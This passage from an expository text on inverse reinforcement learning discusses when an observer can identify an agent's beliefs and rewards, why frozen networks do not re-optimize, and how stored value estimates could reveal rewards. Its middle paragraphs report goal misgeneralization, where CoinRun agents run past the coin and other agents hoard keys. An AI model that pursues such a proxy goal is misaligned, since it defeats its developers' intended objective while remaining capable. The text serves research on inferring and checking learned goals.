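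Batra gives a formula for all the laws that agree in this way. With n states and m actions per state, a law contains mn(n − 1) free numbers. If all its probabilities are positive, the observer cannot determine n(n − 1) of them, or 1/m of the total. The observer can learn more from rewards that depend on the next state, because these can single out one outcome of an action. With such rewards, the observer can determine the law in every state where the agent has at least two actions.

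The ambiguity that remains with rewards r(s,a) does not matter for inferring another reward of this form. Batra proves that for any two laws that agree in this way, each function v has a counterpart w with

v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] = w(s) − γ Ê[w(s′)]

for every state and action. The set of rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy is therefore the same under both laws. An observer could use tasks with known rewards to learn the agent's beliefs this far, then use those beliefs to infer an unknown reward in the same environment. The beliefs would have to stay the same between tasks, and few people would sit through enough of them.

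### Trained networks that do not re-optimize

The theorems assume that the expert finds a new soft-optimal policy whenever the environment changes. A neural network whose training has ended does not do this. Its weights are fixed, and its behavior in a new environment depends on how its training generalizes.

Suppose a network learned to reach L with the original doors. If it keeps pressing left out of habit after the swap, the observer concludes that it likes the left button, as with the agent that was unaware of the swap. If it cannot adapt to the change and presses at random, the equations are x + 9y = 9 and x − 9y = 0, so x = 4.5 and y = 0.5. The observer then attributes half of the network's preference to the button and half to the room.

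Some networks do keep their skills and pursue a consistent goal, though not the intended one. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the best-known example. Researchers trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys later collected every key, even when there were only enough chests to use half of them.

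Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes it from a failure of skill by requiring the agent to remain capable in the new environment. The paper also proves that training in an environment where two goals produce the same behavior can lead to goal misgeneralization. The training process cannot distinguish the two goals in that environment, and neither can an observer.

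A reward for reaching the right end may summarize the CoinRun agents' behavior well, because it predicts how they deal with new obstacles. A habit would not adapt to those obstacles. The revolving door in the two-room example distinguishes planning from habit, because it changes how often an agent that plans and likes the left button presses that button, but not how often a network acting out of habit does.

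The experimenter's choice of levels is therefore crucial. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the true goal there requires different behavior from pursuing a proxy goal. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when such levels are very rare in training and very common afterwards. An observer needs these levels to find out what goal a network learned, but they are also the levels where its training gives the least reason to expect it to plan well.

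Retraining the network in each new environment would make it re-optimize, but the observer would then learn about the training reward, which the developers usually know already, rather than the goal that the original network pursues. If the network can see the layout of each level and was trained on many layouts, the observer can instead treat all the levels as parts of one large environment. It is then reasonable to assume near-optimal behavior in levels like those used in training, but not in others.

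Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this problem:

- *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to pursue one object, or first one object and then another. It asks how well their training history and familiar behavior predict what they do in unfamiliar situations.
- *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write a reward function as code from demonstrations in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. In one test, a single reward had to cover several levels. New agents trained on the inferred rewards sometimes failed to learn the task until the language model added shaping terms.

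Training a new agent on the reward, as in *GRACE*, tests whether an agent can learn the task from the reward, but not whether the reward predicts what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed. To test that, an experimenter would have to fit a reward to a fixed network's behavior in several environments, use it to predict the network's behavior in another, and compare that prediction with a copied policy's.

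*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests IRL as a tool for interpreting the reward models used to train language models. To apply the method of several environments to a language model itself, the experimenter would have to treat whole messages as actions and vary how users or software tools respond to them. If the state were instead the text so far and the action the next word, the transition law would only append the word to the text, and no experiment could change it.

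Trained networks have one advantage over human experts, which is that the observer can look inside. Some reinforcement learning agents store estimates of their action values, including the levels that a policy does not reveal. If these estimates are accurate and the observer knows the transition law, the reward follows from one environment:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

In the two-room example, the value stored for L would be 10 under reward A and 0 under reward B, so the observer would not need to swap the doors. Stored values may be wrong in situations that were rare in training, and many networks, including most language models in ordinary use, do not provide them.
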